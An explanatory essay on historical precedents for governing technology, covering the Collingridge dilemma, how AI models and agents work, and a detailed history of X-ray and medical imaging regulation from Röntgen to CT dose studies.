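# Historical precedents for technology governance, and how AI differs from technologies such as medical imaging

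## What it means to govern a technology, and why people look to the past

Technology governance covers all the ways a society steers a technology: laws, standards, licences, liability, professional rules, treaties and custom. Governments do only part of this work. Engineering societies write specifications, and insurers refuse to cover practices they think too dangerous. Social scientists began to speak of "governance" instead of "government" to include these private and civic bodies, according to *Good governance as a response to discontents?*, a review of what policy on artificial intelligence (AI) could learn from other new technologies.

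When a new technology may do harm, the people making rules for it often ask what happened with earlier ones. An earlier technology is a precedent when someone offers its governance as a guide to governing a new one, and people have proposed many precedents for AI. In May 2023 Sam Altman, chief executive of the AI company OpenAI, told the US Senate that the International Atomic Energy Agency was a precedent for regulating technology, as the historian Elisabeth Röhrlich recounts in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 scholarly works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear case. A working paper from George Washington University, *Lessons from the Past for Regulating AI* (2024), draws on commercial flight, biotechnology and the internet. Medical imaging has an even longer record, since doctors took up X-rays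 within months of their discovery in 1895 and spent decades learning to use them safely.

Official bodies disagreed about whether past technologies are a useful guide to AI well before the present AI systems existed. *Good governance as a response to discontents?* examines 49 policy documents from 2016 to 2018. One of them, a White House paper, lists AI's risks as the sort that come with most transformative technologies. A European Parliament paper from the same year argues that future society will differ so much from past society that the internet and mobile phones cannot serve even as a starting point.

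A precedent can be useful without resembling AI in every way. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) draws on the history of oil and tobacco companies that misrepresented what they knew about their products' harms. It explicitly does not attribute those companies' motives to AI companies. It draws the narrower lesson that the public needs access to what companies know, which can apply even if the industries differ greatly.

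### The tools of governance

The main tools differ in what they act on and in when they take effect. Several work before anyone comes to harm:

- Technical standards are agreed specifications for building or testing something. In 1915 the American Society of Mechanical Engineers published a code for steam boilers, which had a record of deadly explosions, and many US states wrote it into law.
- Licensing applies to people. A pilot needs a licence to carry paying passengers, and the state can take it away.
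- Approval applies to products. Since 1962 a drug company in the United States has had to convince the Food and Drug Administration that a new medicine is safe and effective before selling it. A rule of this kind, under which nobody may sell a product until a regulator has judged evidence of its safety, is pre-market approval.

Liability and accident investigation both respond to harm that has already happened. Under liability, whoever caused an injury pays for it. In 1916 New York's highest court held the Buick company responsible to a driver hurt when a wooden wheel on his car collapsed, although he had bought the car from a dealer and Buick had bought the wheel from another firm. Accident investigators look for causes. The US National Transportation Safety Board examines aircraft crashes, publishes the probable cause and recommends changes, but it cannot fine anyone or issue regulations.

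A moratorium is an agreed temporary halt to a kind of research or use. In the 1970s biologists suspended certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms while experts assessed the danger, then resumed them under tighter laboratory rules. Export controls restrict what may leave a territory. European Union law, for example, requires exporters to get a permit before sending certain sensitive goods, software or technology abroad. Treaties bind states to one another. Telegraph messages crossed borders, so in 1865 a group of states founded the International Telegraph Union in Paris. Agreement can be slow, and Röhrlich points out that governments needed more than a decade after the Second World War to set up the first international nuclear authority.

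Each tool depends on existing knowledge. A regulator who approves products has to know what evidence to ask for, and a court needs an injury that someone can trace to a maker. When a technology is really new, this knowledge may be missing when rules would be easiest to impose.

### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology, made this problem famous in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. He argued that avoiding a technology's harms requires knowing that they exist or are coming while it is still possible to change the technology, and that this seldom happens. Early on, a technology is easy to change, but people know too little about its effects to justify changing it. But, in Collingridge's words, "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow."

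Collingridge's example was the car, as Croy (1996) explains in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*. In 1908 manufacturers and lawmakers could easily have changed how people built and used cars, but no one could have foreseen the effects of leaded petrol or the smog over large cities. Decades later the harms were plain, but changing the car had become very hard. Collingridge attributed this loss of control to interdependence, because other technologies grow up around the first and changing it means changing them too. Politics adds to the difficulty, because firms and users who depend on a technology will defend it.

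Collingridge thought early prediction was hopeless, so he focused on keeping control possible later. He recommended what he called corrigible decisions, whose mistakes come to light quickly and are easy to undo. Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, complain that scholars cite the dilemma far more often than they engage with his remedies. These remedies include keeping several technical options open and preferring systems of many small units to those that depend on a few very large ones.

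Croy objects that corrigibility costs money, and that the amount is hard to know at the start. If nobody in 1908 could foresee air pollution, nobody could estimate the cost of monitoring it, and an engineer told to choose the most correctable design could not have identified it. Croy concludes that Collingridge's advice needs some of the foresight that Collingridge ruled out. He adds that people often have some of this foresight. The consequences of an electric car in 1990 were much easier to forecast than those of the car in 1908, and he thinks many technologies fall between complete ignorance and knowledge that comes too late.

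The best reason to study precedents is that a good one helps people foresee a technology's effects while the technology is still easy to change. People in 1990, for example, could say something sensible about electric cars because they had lived with cars for most of a century. But a bad precedent gives people false confidence at that early stage, which may be worse than admitting ignorance.

Experience since 1980 also counts against the most pessimistic reading of the dilemma. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, treats knowledge and control as separate conditions that vary from case to case. Regulators can anticipate the harm from a new product when it comes through a familiar route, such as fumes from combustion. The causes of plane crashes are complex and hard to predict, but civil aviation is easier to control because a limited number of competent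 organisations fly fairly standard aircraft with several layers of protection, and strict safety rules face little political opposition. Chlorofluorocarbons were among the harder cases. They were thought harmless until scientists discovered in the 1970s that they could destroy the ozone layer, and by then industry was already using them on a large scale.

The same article puts AI in one of its difficult groups, together with nanotechnology and synthetic biology. Each is a loose collection of methods that share a name, so a rule defined by that name can easily cover too much or too little. The article predates today's AI systems, but its warning still applies, because a rule for "AI" would have to cover both a spam filter and a system that writes software.

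*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), the main international assessment of AI risks, describes a problem closely related to Collingridge's, which it calls the "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve quickly while evidence about their risks arrives slowly. Governments that act early may lock in measures that do not work, and governments that wait for firm evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm. Collingridge worried mainly that a technology would become too entrenched to change, whereas Bengio and colleagues also worry about the harm that may occur while governments wait.

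### General-purpose and dual-use technologies

Two properties of a technology make the dilemma worse. The first is being general-purpose, which means that the technology spreads through most of the economy, keeps improving, and makes research in the industries that use it more productive. The economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg described such technologies in *General Purpose Technologies "Engines of Growth?"* (1992). They suggested the steam engine and the electric motor as past examples, and semiconductors and computers as probable successors. The National Science Board's *General Purpose Technologies* (2018) adds electricity, the factory system and the internet.

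The third of those marks causes most of the difficulty for governance. Many of the effects of an electric motor depend on what other people invent with it, and no regulator could examine those inventions when the motor first went on sale. That is one reason societies have tended to regulate the products that use electricity, such as lifts and kettles, as well as the electricity supply.

The second property is dual use. EUR-Lex's *Dual-use export controls*, a summary of European Union law, defines dual-use items as those that can serve both civil and military purposes. In debates about AI, the term usually covers anything people can use for both beneficial and harmful ends, whether or not the use is military. This wider sense fits AI better, since criminals can use a language model to write fraudulent messages. But it includes so many technologies that calling one dual-use does not settle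 how strictly to control it. Röhrlich warns against assuming that nuclear technology came with a clear line between peaceful and dangerous uses. States argued over that line in most of the crises about the spread of nuclear weapons.

### AI models and AI agents

An AI model is a program whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from instructions written by a programmer. It consists largely of a very long list of numbers, called weights, that determine how it turns an input into an output. In training, an algorithm compares the model's outputs with examples and adjusts the weights to reduce the errors. Bengio and colleagues describe two broad stages of training. Pre-training runs for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and gives the model a wide base of information. Post-training then refines the model, for instance by rewarding answers that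 people prefer or solutions that a computer can check. The best-known models are large language models, which work mainly with text and computer code, though many now also handle images and sound.

A model is only one part of what a customer uses. ChatGPT, for example, is an AI system that combines models with a chat window, content filters and web access. The distinction matters for regulation because one model can be used in thousands of products made by different companies. A developer can also publish a model's weights for anyone to download and run, which makes it an open-weight model. The developer cannot recall copies once they have spread, so control can pass quickly from the developer to others.

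An AI agent is an AI model that chooses and carries out a series of actions with software tools to complete a task. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) finds that researchers still have no accepted definition and that leading companies emphasize different things. OpenAI emphasizes completing tasks independently for a user, while Anthropic emphasizes the model's control over its own process. *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is*, from an OECD expert group, defines agents as systems that perceive and act on their surroundings with some autonomy, using tools as needed to reach goals.

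There is more agreement about the mechanism. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for the Australian government, describe a loop in which the agent plans, acts, observes the outcome and repeats. Suppose a programmer asks an agent to find out why a web page will not load. The steps might run as follows:

1. The model receives the request and a list of the tools available to it. It produces a piece of text that names a tool and says how to use it, for instance to open the error log.
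2. The model cannot open a file by itself. The software around it, known as the harness, reads the text, opens the log and adds the contents to the model's input.
3. The model processes the request again, now together with the log, and produces the next action, perhaps a change to one line of code followed by a test.
4. The harness makes the change, runs the test and returns the result. If the test fails, the error message becomes part of the input and the model can try another repair.

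The loop ends when the model gives a final answer, stops to ask a question, or reaches a limit the operator set, such as a maximum number of rounds. Words such as "choose" and "plan" are shorthand for a pattern of outputs, and Reid and colleagues caution that these words imply nothing about human-like understanding.

The programmer in this example specified the goal but not the steps. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* (2024) uses this difference to distinguish agents from workflows. In a workflow, a programmer fixes the order of steps in advance and the model carries out each one, while in an agent the model's own outputs determine what happens next. Loops of this kind, such as those in self-driving cars and chess programs, existed before language models. Reid and colleagues see the range of tasks as what is new, because the same agent can handle customer queries and edit code.

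Autonomy is the degree to which a system chooses its own steps. It depends partly on ability, since a weak model soon goes wrong, and partly on permission, since an operator can require approval before every action. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how often users waived approval in Claude Code, the company's programming agent, which asks before each action by default. Newer users let it run without any approval checks in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. But the experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for beginners. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving every step to watching and intervening. The data come from one company's customers in late 2025 and early 2026, and do not show whether people intervened when it mattered.

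AI agents have since become more capable and more common. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that incidents are increasing and that agent developers generally lack standard safety practices.

### Four views of the precedents

People who agree on these facts draw different conclusions about which history applies. Some expect society to absorb AI much as it absorbed electricity and computers, gradually and mostly through existing institutions. Others want the stricter regimes that governments built for hazardous technologies such as medicines, aircraft and nuclear energy. A third group thinks AI differs in kind from all of these, because no earlier technology chose its own steps to carry out tasks in so many fields. Sceptics consider any historical comparison an unreliable guide.

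Academic specialists mostly hold that society shapes technology. Technology and Society's *Is the AI "Revolution" the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* cites that consensus against politicians and computer scientists who talk about AI as an independent force. AI agents make the argument harder to settle, because people still decide whether to build an agent, which tools to connect and how much autonomy to allow, but they do not decide each action it then takes. The answer therefore depends largely on whether AI systems stay under their operators' control and whether there is time to learn from mistakes before one is too large to repair.

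## How X-rays and later medical imaging were brought under rules

People had time to learn from their mistakes with medical imaging. Several hundred early operators died in the process, but no single mistake was large enough to discredit the technology or harm a whole society. Over roughly a century, doctors, physicists and lawmakers worked out how to measure the hazard, how much of it to allow and who should be responsible for it.

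### Discovery and the first injuries

On 8 November 1895 Wilhelm Röntgen, professor of physics at Würzburg in Germany, was experimenting with electrical discharges in a glass tube when he noticed a coated panel glowing nearby. The unknown rays that caused the glow passed easily through flesh and less easily through bone. He published a first account in late December, according to *The great Galway x rays case 1904*, an article on an early negligence trial. Anyone with a suitable tube and a source of high voltage could repeat the experiment, and no law prevented it. By May 1896 the inventor Thomas Edison was demonstrating a fluoroscope, which shows live X-ray images on a fluorescent screen, at an exhibition in New York. Hundreds of people queued to see their own bones, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Clarence Dally*.

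X-rays soon caused injuries. *Hazards of ionising radiation* (Doll, 1995) describes an experimenter who, within three months, had given himself a bald patch by trying to detect a coin through his head. Within a year, many workers had burned hands.

For several years nobody could agree on what caused the burns. Some blamed ozone or particles of platinum from the tube, and the first president of Britain's Röntgen Society suspected electric charges. In *A Protest against the Fear of Dermatitis*, one early practitioner described often holding their face within a few inches of the tube, with no ill effects, so that others could view "a living skull". *Burning by Röntgen Rays*, an 1898 letter by the Boston dentist William Rollins, insisted that if anything about the new rays was well established, it was that they could not burn. Rollins cited an experiment in which a tube that gave off no X-rays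 still produced severe burns. This showed that electrical discharges could injure skin, but not that X-rays were harmless. In 1900, Robert Kienböck's experiments on rats convinced most researchers that the rays themselves did the damage.

Rollins repeated the finding in 1901 and became the leading advocate of protection. In *Radiation*, a chapter in the European Environment Agency's history of neglected warnings, Lambert credits him with more than 200 papers between 1900 and 1904 urging doctors to use as little exposure as possible. Rollins also proposed one of the first safety tests. An operator placed a photographic plate outside the shielded tube, and if the plate had not fogged after seven minutes, the shielding was good enough. The test relied on the plate's sensitivity because nobody yet knew how much radiation the body could tolerate.

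All this came too late for Clarence Dally, a glassblower who worked as Edison's assistant. Dally tested tubes by holding his hand in the beam for hours at a time. By 1900 he had sores on his hands and face, and when his left hand became too painful he switched to the right. Surgeons amputated his left arm, then four fingers of his right hand, then the right arm. He died of cancer in October 1904, aged 39. Edison had already given up X-ray work and told a reporter that he was afraid of the rays.

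*Early X-ray workers* (Kemerink, van Engelshoven and colleagues, 2015) estimates the risk of dying from X-ray work, starting from a memorial book with biographies of 404 people who died after working with radiation. Nobody had recorded the total number of workers, so Kemerink and colleagues calculated what fraction of the names in the book appeared on the membership lists of radiological societies and used it to estimate the size of the workforce. A person who began X-ray work in 1896 had perhaps a 10–25% chance of eventually dying from it. For people who began between 1900 and 1908 the chance was 1–2%, and by 1935 it was close to zero. Kemerink and colleagues concede that the 1896 figure is rough, but the risk clearly fell.

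Most of that decline came before any government regulated X-rays. Equipment improved, especially after William Coolidge's new tube of 1913, and operators changed their habits. They had a strong reason to, because their own hands were in the beam.

Cancer took much longer to appear than burns did. Workers who died of skin cancer died on average 30 years after they first used X-rays. The profession was therefore always seeing the effects of practices it had long since abandoned, with those of its current practices still to come.

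### Voluntary rules and protection committees

John Dennis, a New York journalist, argued in 1899 that states should license X-ray operators and that injuring a patient should be a crime. Lambert notes that many decades passed before anyone acted on his proposals. Patients could sue, and in February 1904 a Dublin court heard Ireland's first medical negligence case over X-rays. But suing was of little use to patients whose cancer might not appear until 20 years later.

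The first rules came from professional societies. The German Radiological Society published some in 1913, and Britain's Röntgen Society recommended a code of practice in 1915. Meinhold's *The Evolution of Radiation Protection* summarises the guidance from this period: a qualified doctor with X-ray experience should be in charge, tubes should be enclosed, commercial shields should be tested, and operators should stop using their own hands to check the strength of a tube. Doll found little sign that practitioners took notice of this guidance.

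The advice to test shields was sound because buyers could not judge protective equipment by looking at it. *Ineffectual Protection in Radiology* (1913) reported that Th. Nogier, a physician in Lyon, had shown his colleagues a leaded rubber cap that let X-rays through, a plate of "lead glass" that was ordinary glass, and spectacles with one protective lens and one useless one. Sellers' assurances were also unreliable. In *Dangers Incurred by the X-Ray Operator*, Eller (1920) told fellow dentists that he had asked about protection when he bought his machine and heard "over and over again" that he needed no lead screen. About a year later, a rash broke out on the fingers of his right hand.

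The First World War led many more people to operate X-ray machines, some of them with poor training. In March 1921 the prominent British radiologist Ironside Bruce died, and newspapers asked whether hospitals shielded their tubes properly. The Röntgen Society complained about lurid journalism, but two months later radiologists, physicists and pathologists met in London to form a protection committee. Medical and scientific societies and the National Physical Laboratory nominated its members. Its notice, *X-Ray and Radium Protection Committee* (1921), promised further research and a statement on protecting workers. American radiologists had set up their own committee in 1920.

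In 1928 the International Congress of Radiology in Stockholm adopted the British recommendations with small changes and founded an international committee, now the International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP). The committee could only make recommendations, and some of its early advice was odd, such as a passage Lambert quotes on the special importance of an outdoor hobby for radiation workers. Still, its recommendations gave every country the same starting point, and governments later wrote them into law.

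### How the dose limit fell

For the first three decades of X-ray use, there was no standard unit of exposure in which to set a limit, and operators judged a tube's output by how much it reddened skin. In 1925 the physicist Arthur Mutscheller proposed a limit of one-hundredth of a skin-reddening dose per month. He had estimated the exposure of staff in well-shielded rooms, found no injuries among them, and divided their exposure by ten for safety. He called the limit a tolerance dose, meaning an amount that a body could take indefinitely without harm.

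The roentgen, which the profession adopted in 1928, replaced reddened skin with a physical measurement. X-rays knock electrons off molecules in air, and the roentgen expresses the amount of electric charge this produces in a fixed quantity of air. Later units describe what happens in the body:

- The gray measures the energy that tissue absorbs, at one joule per kilogram. The older rad is a hundredth of a gray.
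- The sievert adjusts the absorbed energy for how harmful the type of radiation is and, for whole-body limits, for how sensitive each organ is. The older rem is a hundredth of a sievert. A millisievert is a thousandth.

For X-rays, one roentgen corresponds to roughly one rad and one rem, or about 10 millisieverts. Hamada and Fujimichi (2014) caution in *Classification of radiation effects for dose limitation purposes* that no simple formula converts the roentgen exactly, but the approximation is good enough to compare limits.

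In 1934 the international committee recommended its first tolerance dose for workers, 0.2 roentgen a day. Over about 250 working days, that comes to 50 roentgens a year, or roughly 500 millisieverts. This is about 25 times the ICRP's current recommended limit of 20 millisieverts a year, averaged over five years, and about 10 times the US legal limit for nuclear industry workers. The US limit is 5 rem, or 50 millisieverts, a year, according to E&E News' *NRC considers eliminating half century old radiation standard* (2026).

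| Year | Limit for workers | Approximate millisieverts a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1925 | One-hundredth of a skin-reddening dose a month (Mutscheller's proposal) | 700 |
| 1934 | 0.2 roentgen a day (international) | 500 |
| 1936 | 0.1 roentgen a day (United States) | 250 |
| 1949 | 0.3 rem a week (US, British and Canadian experts) | 150 |
| 1957 | 5 rem a year (international) | 50 |
| 1990 | 10 rem over five years (international) | 20 on average |

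Better evidence drove most of these reductions. The tolerance dose was based on the assumption that radiation had no effect below a threshold. In 1927 the zoologist Hermann Muller showed that X-rays cause mutations in fruit flies roughly in proportion to the dose, with no obvious threshold. Experts accepted this for inherited damage but believed they could prevent cancer by preventing visible injury. In 1944 a physician named March compared death notices and found that leukaemia accounted for 4.57% of deaths among American radiologists and 0.44% among other doctors, though he drew only a cautious conclusion. By 1952, studies of atomic bomb survivors in Japan had removed most of the doubt by showing clearly that radiation raises the risk of leukaemia.

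NCRP's *Permissible Dose from External Sources* records that the American protection committee decided in June 1948 to lower its limit. The following year, experts from the United States, Britain and Canada concluded that any exposure might carry some risk. The limit, now called the "maximum permissible dose", therefore marked the most risk the experts thought acceptable rather than a safe level, and employers were still expected to reduce exposure below it. In 1977 the ICRP set out three principles that most countries now follow. Every use of radiation must do more good than harm, every dose must be as low as reasonably achievable once costs are considered, and no worker or member of the public may exceed the limit.

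These principles rest on the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that the added risk of cancer is proportional to dose, down to zero. The ICRP estimated around 1990 that each rem adds about 4 in 10,000 to a worker's chance of dying from cancer. By that estimate, a worker who receives 2 rem (20 millisieverts) in a year has an added risk of about 8 in 10,000, and one who receives the 1934 limit of 50 rem a year has an added risk of 2% for every year worked. The estimate comes largely from atomic bomb survivors, many of whom received high doses in an instant, so applying it to small doses spread over years is an extrapolation.

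People still dispute the rules that follow from this model. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) regulates nuclear energy and radioactive materials, though not X-ray machines. In July the NRC (2026) proposed to drop the "as low as reasonably achievable" rule while keeping its dose limits. Fortune (2026) reports that facilities would have to take stricter precautions as doses approached the limit, and connects the change to President Trump's plan to expand nuclear power. The American Institute of Physics (AIP) reports that the proposal keeps the linear model. Critics at the Union of Concerned Scientists find it inconsistent to keep the model but drop the rule. They have a point, because if every dose carries some risk, a worker just under the limit still gains from a lower dose. How much an employer should spend on that gain is a value judgment that can't be derived from the model.

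### The shoe-fitting fluoroscope

The rules hardly applied outside hospitals. From about 1920, shoe shops in the United States installed wooden cabinets with an X-ray tube in the base. A child stood on top with their feet in a slot, and the child, a parent and the salesman each looked through a viewer at the bones inside the new shoes. According to *Shoe-Fitting Fluoroscope (ca. 1930-1940)*, from ORAU's museum of radiation history, about 10,000 of these machines were in use in the United States in the early 1950s, along with about 3,000 in Britain and 1,000 in Canada.

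Shoe-fitting fluoroscopes gave a substantial dose of radiation for very little benefit. Measurements in the late 1940s found that a typical 20-second viewing delivered 7 to 14 roentgens to the feet. The pelvis received 30 to 170 millirem, and the upper end of that range was more than an American radiation worker was then supposed to receive in a day. Smithsonian magazine's *Better Feet Through Radiation* quotes the historians Jacalyn Duffin and Charles Hayter, who called the machine "an elaborate form of advertising designed to sell shoes."

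Radiologists may have tried early on to stop the trade in shoe-fitting X-ray machines. Clarence Karrer, who worked for his father's surgical supply firm in Milwaukee, said he built the machines around 1924 until radiologists asked him to stop because the machines "lowered the dignity of the profession." By his account, he agreed, and a colleague then left the firm and patented the device. The story rests on a letter written in 1978, and ORAU could confirm only parts of it, but it fits what happened later, since radiologists had no authority over shoe shops.

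The first official response to X-ray machines in shoe shops was a technical standard, which may have prolonged the problem. It limited the dose but did not address whether shops should use X-rays at all. In 1946 the American Standards Association recommended no more than 2 roentgens to the feet in a five-second exposure, and no more than 12 exposures a year for a child. Surveys found that over 60% of inspected machines exceeded the dose limit. When states began to adopt differing rules, manufacturers asked a national body of industrial hygienists for a uniform standard, received one in 1950, and then advertised that their machines met it.

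Stricter measures followed once doctors' organisations issued public warnings. The District of Columbia allowed only licensed physiotherapists to operate shoe-fitting X-ray machines, and Massachusetts later required a licensed physician. Few shoe shops employed either. Pennsylvania banned the machines in 1957, and insurance companies also applied pressure. By 1960 the machines had largely disappeared from American shops, and by 1970, according to Lawrence (2008), 33 states had banned them. Duffin and Hayter found no comparable law in Britain or Canada, where some shops kept using the machines until at least 1970.

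ORAU knows of no reported injuries to customers, though a shoe model needed a leg amputated after a severe burn. The lack of reports is weak evidence of safety, because a cancer that appeared decades later would have been very hard to connect with a few visits to a shoe shop, and no one kept a record of who used the machines.

### Patients, and the laws that followed

Doctors also took a long time to recognise delayed harm to their patients. From the early 1900s Rollins had warned against X-raying pregnant women. Half a century later the British epidemiologist Alice Stewart linked such X-rays to leukaemia in the children. Medical authorities at first rejected her findings, but other researchers then replicated them. Lambert cites an estimate by Doll that these examinations had caused about 5% of childhood cancers, or around 75 cases a year in Britain and 300 in the United States.

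Doctors who treated tuberculosis by collapsing a lung used fluoroscopy to check it repeatedly. Mackenzie's *Breast Cancer Following Multiple Fluoroscopies* described 40 women who later developed breast cancer. The first case to draw attention to the link was a woman who had undergone more than 200 fluoroscopies within four years, about 15 years earlier.

Britain had no legal regulations on radiation safety until 1961, and none on medical exposure until 1988. In the United States, federal law developed in stages, each covering something the previous one had left out.

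The Radiation Control for Health and Safety Act of 1968 required the government to set performance standards for electronic products that emit radiation, and required manufacturers to certify that their products complied. Congress passed it after General Electric found that some of its colour televisions gave off too many X-rays, but it also covered medical machines. Manufacturers had to repair, replace or refund defective products. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) enforces the law, and its standard for diagnostic X-ray equipment took effect in 1974. The act has few provisions on who may operate a machine or when a patient needs an X-ray. States license doctors and register machines, but several still do not license the technologists who take the images.

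The Medical Device Amendments of 1976, passed after injuries from the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device, added checks before sale and sorted medical devices into three classes by risk. Only the riskiest class generally needs full pre-market approval. Most X-ray equipment is in the middle class, where a manufacturer can usually sell a new model after showing that it is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The FDA has also reviewed software as a device, and in 1998 it approved programs that flag suspicious areas on mammograms, according to *Intersection of artificial intelligence and medicine* (Jorstad, 2020).

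The Mammography Quality Standards Act of 1992 regulated clinics, because a well-built machine can still produce poor images in a badly run clinic. Mammography uses low-dose X-rays to look for breast cancer, often in women without symptoms, and image quality had varied widely. Too low a dose can also do harm, because it can produce an unclear image that hides a tumour. Each clinic needs a certificate to operate and is inspected every year. The doctors who interpret the images, the technologists who take them and the physicists who check the equipment must all meet training requirements. The radiation dose may not exceed 3 milligray per view, measured on a standard test object that imitates a breast. No other kind of imaging in the United States is regulated as completely at the federal level.

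### CT scans

Computed tomography (CT) combines X-ray measurements from many angles into cross-sectional pictures. It reached hospitals in the early 1970s and can reveal bleeding in the brain or a ruptured organ within minutes. A CT scan of the abdomen typically gives a patient a radiation dose of about 8 millisieverts, compared with 0.1 or less for a chest X-ray. The dose limits that protect workers do not apply to patients, because a patient is supposed to benefit from the exposure. Patients' protection therefore depends on the doctor who orders the scan and the staff who run it.

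In February 2008, Cedars-Sinai Medical Center in Los Angeles changed the settings on a scanner used to examine blood flow in the brains of possible stroke patients, because staff wanted clearer images. The new settings delivered about eight times the expected dose, 3 to 4 gray to the head when the maximum should have been about 0.5. Skin begins to redden at about 2 gray, according to Kemerink and colleagues. The scanner displayed the dose, but nobody acted on it for 18 months, and the scanner reused the same incorrect settings for each new patient. The hospital discovered the problem in August 2009 after a patient reported losing hair. It first counted 206 affected patients and later raised the number to 260.

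The FDA then looked elsewhere and identified about 385 overexposed patients at six hospitals. It concluded that the scanners would not have caused overexposure if staff had followed the instructions, and it asked manufacturers to add warnings about high doses and improve training. California passed a law in 2010 that requires hospitals to record CT doses and report serious errors. All the earlier federal laws were in force during the overdoses, but a lawful machine in a respected hospital still harmed patients because federal rules did not require anyone to compare the dose on the screen with the normal dose.

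In *Projected Lifetime Cancer Risks From Current Computed Tomography Imaging*, Smith-Bindman and colleagues (2025) examined the risk from ordinary CT use rather than from accidents like the one at Cedars-Sinai. They estimated that the 93 million scans performed in the United States in 2023 would eventually cause about 103,000 cancers, or roughly one for every 900 scans. If scanning continued at that rate, they calculated, CT could account for about 5% of new cancer diagnoses.

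They estimated these cancers from radiation doses rather than observing them. They took dose records for about 120,000 scans at 143 US hospitals and clinics, and calculated the radiation that reached each patient's organs. They then scaled these doses up to the national total by age, sex and type of scan, and applied risk estimates based mainly on atomic bomb survivors. Children faced a higher risk per scan, but adults accounted for most of the projected cancers because they had most of the scans. When the team varied its assumptions, the total ranged from 80,000 to 127,000.

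The American College of Radiology, which represents US radiologists, objected that the result came from a statistical model and that no study had directly linked CT scans to cancer. It worried that patients would refuse scans they needed. The criticism of the model is partly right, because the range of 80,000 to 127,000 assumes that risk rises linearly with dose. If very small doses do less harm than that, the true figure could be well below the range. But the claim that no study had shown a direct link is too strong. EPI-CT, a study of nearly a million people in nine European countries who had CT scans when young, found in 2023 that blood cancers became more common as the dose to the bone marrow rose. The projection also counts only harm, so it cannot show how many scans were worth the risk, and many surely were.

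### Why the rules worked, and where they fell short

The most important condition for regulating X-rays was a measurable dose. Before a standard unit was adopted in 1928, a protection committee could tell operators to be careful but could not specify how much exposure to allow. Afterwards, inspectors could compare a meter reading beside a machine with a numerical limit, and researchers could relate doses to disease. The first limits were far too high, but even with an imperfect unit they were precise enough for later evidence to correct them.

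The machines were also easy to find. They were heavy, expensive and made by fairly few companies, so a state could register them and a federal standard could cover most of them by regulating their manufacturers. They had few enough uses that a legislature could judge each one separately, for example by banning X-rays in shoe shops without affecting hospitals.

Medicine also had a licensed profession, with societies that could write rules and members who could lose their right to practise. One drawback was that doctors were slow to accept bad news about their own methods, as Stewart found. The historians Lindee, Rentetzi and Creager (2025) argue that political and industrial interests shaped the assessment of radiation risks, usually with little or no input from the people exposed.

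An X-ray machine produces radiation only when someone operates it, and it stops when the power goes off. Radioactive materials emit radiation without power or an operator. In 1987, four people died after scavengers in Goiânia, Brazil, took apart an abandoned radiotherapy unit that contained caesium-137. An abandoned X-ray machine would not have exposed them to radiation. An AI agent also differs from an X-ray machine, because it can continue through many steps after a person starts it.

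These conditions protected operators better than patients. Operators could see their own burns, and their employers had to keep their exposure under a fixed limit. Patients rely mainly on someone else to judge that the scan is worthwhile and the dose no higher than necessary. *Protecting patients by training physicians in fluoroscopic radiation management* describes a 1994 FDA warning to hospitals that long fluoroscopic procedures had caused burns, some of which needed skin grafts. Lambert cites British estimates from 1990 that about 20% of X-ray examinations were clinically unhelpful and that known methods could cut the total dose to patients by nearly half. Later British measurements showed that the dose for the same examination could differ more than tenfold between hospitals.

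## The view that AI will be absorbed as electricity and computers were

Some people expect society to absorb AI as it did electricity and computers, and conclude that AI needs no exceptional controls. X-ray machines had few uses, so lawmakers could consider each one separately, but electricity and computers spread into nearly every workplace, and no single agency governed either. Firms slowly learned how to use them, while insurers, courts and existing regulators adjusted their rules.

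The best-known case for this view is *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. Their "normal" technologies include major ones such as electricity and the internet. They describe AI as a tool, predict that it will remain one for the foreseeable future, and recommend treating it as one. They reject the idea that AI is like a separate species that will escape human direction as it becomes more capable. They expect its largest effects to take decades.

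### Four stages, each with its own speed limit

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a better AI model changes little by itself. Several things have to happen between a discovery in a laboratory and a change in the economy, and each has its own causes of delay:

- Invention produces new methods, such as large language models. Researchers can move quickly here, but they tend to crowd around popular ideas. For decades most of them neglected neural networks, the technique behind today's models.
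- Innovation turns methods into products, such as a code editor with AI built in. Developers have to make the product reliable, and often they can only do so by trying it under real conditions.
- In early adoption, individuals start to use the products. They need time to change their habits and to learn what a product does badly.
- Adaptation is the change in organisations, laws and professional norms that lets people make full use of the technology. It is often the slowest stage, because many people have to agree to it.

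The last two stages together make up diffusion, the spread of a technology from its first products to ordinary use throughout society.

Self-driving cars illustrate the delay in the second stage. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, could teach itself chess in a few hours by playing against itself because losing a game harmed no one. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better software let them drive in more places and data from those drives improved the software further. But a crash can kill someone, so companies could expand where the cars drove only a little at a time, and the process took more than two decades.

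A capable system may still be too unreliable to use. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote at a machine-learning conference in Seoul in July, Narayanan (2026) described an AI agent that completes 70% of its tasks. If it always succeeds at the same 70%, a company can use it for just those tasks, but if it fails unpredictably three times in ten, someone has to check everything it does. The usual benchmarks give both agents the same score. Narayanan's team found that reliability had risen by only five or ten percentage points over about two years, while accuracy rose dramatically.

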